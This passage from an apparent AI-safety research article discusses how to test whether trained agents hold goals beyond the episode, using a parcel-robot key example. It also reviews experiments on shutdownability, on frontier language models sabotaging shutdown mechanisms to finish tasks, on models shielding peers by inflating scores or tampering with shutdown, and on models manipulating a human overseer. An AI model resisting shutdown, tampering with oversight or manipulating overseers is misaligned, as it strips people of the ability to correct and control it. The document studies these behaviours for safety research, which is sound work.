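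To use this method on the parcel robot, developers would need several robots with the same goal and different horizons, and they have no reliable way to make them. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) points out that the earlier results it reviews assume exponential discounting, the kind used so far, which applies the same discount rate at every step. A goal confined to the episode can give full weight to the last step and none to the step after it, so an estimated discount rate close to 1 would not tell us whether the goal stops at the end of the episode.

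### Tests that separate the explanations

Varying the environment is the most practical of these methods, because developers can build as many test situations as they like. The table shows how often a robot would keep the key in four of them, assuming that goals about places are evenly spread, the robot has a clock, it stays in whichever place it enters, and no choice affects the training reward. In every column but the last, a robot without the key goes to the open yard and a robot with it goes to an office. The figures for the habit come from the earlier model with two adjustable scores.

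| Explanation | Three offices, open before the end | Three offices, open after the end | One office, open after the end | Key opens nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal about places reached within the episode | 75% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Beyond-episode goal about places | 75% | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| Habit of keeping keys | 99% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
| Coin toss at every tie | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

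Changing when the offices open can separate a goal within the episode from one that extends beyond it. If they open after the episode ends, only the second still favors keeping the key. Reducing the three offices to one can separate a goal from a habit. Both choices then lead to the same number of outcomes, so a robot with a goal about places has no general tendency to keep the key, while a robot with a habit of keeping it does so as often as before. The original three offices must differ in ways that could matter to a goal, because otherwise they count as a single outcome.

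Developers can also keep the building the same and change when they tell the robot the episode will end. Suppose the offices open at step 12, and developers tell the robot in some runs that the episode will end at step 10 and in others that it will end at step 20. A robot with a within-episode goal should keep the key more often when told the later end, while one with a beyond-episode goal should keep it equally often in both cases. This test requires the robot to believe what it is told, and a robot whose training episodes always ended at step 10 may still act as if every episode ends there.

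The percentages in the table describe many possible robots. To measure a percentage for one robot, its developers have to vary the places too, using a new key, three new offices and a new yard in each test. If the robot's goal ranks each set of places independently, each choice is separate evidence. Suppose the offices always open after the end and the robot keeps the key in 15 of 20 tests. A 75% tendency makes this result about 14 times as likely as a 50% tendency does, and about 9 times as likely as the 91% habit does. If the short-horizon explanations are half neutral and half habit, the 10% probability of a long-horizon goal rises to about 54%, almost as high as after a single payment.

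That figure depends heavily on assuming that goals are evenly spread, and a robot that started out keeping three keys in four would produce the same count without any goal. Developers should therefore run the same tests on the starting model. If it keeps the key just as often, reinforcement learning probably didn't create the tendency. The comparison can't show whether the tendency serves a long-range goal, because a pretrained model might already have picked up such goals from human writing.

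Results from test buildings may also fail to carry over to other places. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether an agent that accepts shutdown in one environment will do so in a similar one. They prove that if every policy within ε of optimal in the first environment shuts down in fewer than N steps on average, then every policy within ε/2 of optimal in a sufficiently similar environment shuts down in fewer than N + 1 steps on average, provided that it doesn't "play dead" by entering a state that looks almost like shutdown but that it can leave. Without this condition, an arbitrarily small change to the environment can produce an agent that never shuts down.

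A tie can defeat this guarantee even before the environment changes. If shutting down and carrying on are equally good at every step, some optimal policy never shuts down. The theorem requires all near-optimal policies to shut down, so it doesn't apply, even if the agent in the test always shuts down.

### Agents that can prolong a run

The published experiments that come closest to these tests let an agent choose how long it keeps running. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, trained small agents to collect coins on a grid. In their main example, a run ends after four steps unless the agent presses a button that adds four more. The best coin the agent can reach is worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. Ten agents trained on an ordinary coin reward learned to press the button almost every time.

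The button leads to a more valuable coin before the run ends, so the choice isn't a tie. That coin could explain behavior that someone might see as a preference for staying switched on.

Thornley and colleagues trained ten other agents with a reward that discourages choosing the same length repeatedly. They grouped the runs into series of 64. In run number i, the reward for a coin of value c is

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

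Here N is the number of earlier runs in the series with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, m is the most the agent could collect at the length it chose, and λ is 0.9. Suppose the first run was long. If the second is also long, N is 1 and the agent earns 0.9^0.5, or about 0.95, for collecting the best coin. If the second is short, N is 0 and the agent earns 0.9^−0.5, or about 1.05, for the best coin.

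The agents cannot tell which run of the series they are in, so they can't alternate between lengths. The best policy is to choose a length at random and then collect the most valuable coins available at that length. The trained agents did this, pressing the button about half the time. The entropy of their choice of length was 0.99 bits out of a possible 1, compared with 0.20 for the agents with the ordinary reward. They collected about 90% of what was available at the length they chose, compared with about 94% for the other group.

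Dividing by m makes the best reward equal for both lengths, which on its own would create a tie. But the factor for repetition gives the agents a reason to randomize, so they learned the even split for reward. The reward in one run depends on the earlier runs, so the incentivized episode is the whole series, and a longer run doesn't take the agent past the end of that episode.

Another experiment by Thornley and colleagues comes close to a tie. They left out the division by m, fixed one coin's value at 1 and varied the other's from 0.01 to 100. When the second coin is worth about 1, the ordinary reward hardly distinguishes the two lengths. Their discussion concerns the agents with the special reward. Those agents' entropy stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, so they chose the rarer length at least 11% of the time.

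Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They tested a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,000 written versions of the coin problem. After training on the ordinary reward, it chose the longer run every time. After training on the special reward, it chose the longer run 436 times and the shorter one 564 times, always with the best coin for that length. In a separate test of 100 prompts, the models could raise their expected reward by influencing a human overseer. The model trained on the ordinary reward did so 91% of the time, and the one trained on the special reward did so 47%.

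A later write-up of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports tests on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, before and after the special training. In 500 prompts, the model could give something up to change when it was shut down. Qwen's average probability of doing so fell from 0.62 before the training to 0.30 after it, and Llama's fell from 0.42 to 0.23.

This looks like the payment for the key, but in these prompts the model gets a return within the task. In one of them, the model is writing a speech. If it leaves the shutdown time alone, it has a 60% chance of scoring 4 and a 40% chance of scoring 9, for an average of 6. If it gives up one point from either score to change the shutdown time, the chance of having enough time for the better speech rises to 70%, and the average becomes 6.5. A model that cares only about the speech therefore has a good reason to give up the point.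 Still, the experiment's comparison with the starting model shows that training can change how a model treats its own running time in a kind of problem that the training didn't contain.

### Language models and shutdown

Other experiments test how a language model responds when its task is about to be interrupted. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Several, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on the strength and clarity of the prompt's instruction to allow shutdown.

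In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind investigated whether this behavior reflects a wish to survive or confusion about instructions. In their version, the model works through math problems, fetching each one with a command. When it fetches the third, it learns that the next request will shut the machine down. The researchers counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately made that request.

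Gemini 2.5 Pro complied with shutdown in 7% of 1,000 runs when given no advance instruction about shutdown, and in 84% when the prompt told it to allow shutdown. It complied every time when the prompt made clear that allowing shutdown took priority over the math problems, even when told that it would be wiped and replaced. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 runs with the clarified instructions.

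The researchers also tried requesting shutdown after the model had submitted its answers. This resembles the test that changes when the offices open, since staying on could no longer help with the task. All three models complied every time. Gemini had no refusals in 1,000 runs, so a refusal rate much above 0.3% would be surprising in this setting. The result suggests that the earlier resistance came from a goal of finishing the task, which the model can satisfy within the episode.

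But it doesn't tell us how these models break ties, because they were instructed to shut down. A model that follows instructions will comply even if it has a mild preference for staying on. The models may also have recognized the test. In a third of Gemini's non-compliant runs without an advance instruction, its written reasoning raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Another research group found that its own clarified prompts did not eliminate the resistance, and the DeepMind researchers confirmed that those prompts worked less well in their version too. Because the behavior varies this much with wording, it is a poor measure of a weak preference.

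Resistance to shutdown can be harmful even if the model's goal is confined to its current task. A model could work out in each task that staying on would help it finish, and so resist shutdown every time without having a goal that lasts from one task to the next.

*From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* (Yang) collects findings about a different behavior, in which models protect other models from shutdown by inflating those models' scores or tampering with the shutdown mechanism, often without an explicit incentive. The short-horizon explanation that fits the math problems fits less easily here, because protecting another model may bring no benefit within the task. But protecting another model also doesn't give the protecting model more options, and a habit of helping others, learned from human writing, could produce the behavior.

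As of October 2026, no published experiment appears to isolate options that don't reduce the training reward and become useful only after the episode. Fairly small changes to the prompts about running time would do this. Both answers would have to earn the same score, and one would let the model keep something, such as an access token. The experimenters would vary whether the token works before the final scoring or only afterwards, and how many different things it opens. They would include a token that opens nothing and give the same prompts to the starting model. They would also have to keep the answers out of any later training, because a model that expected its answers to affect its training would no longer face a tie.
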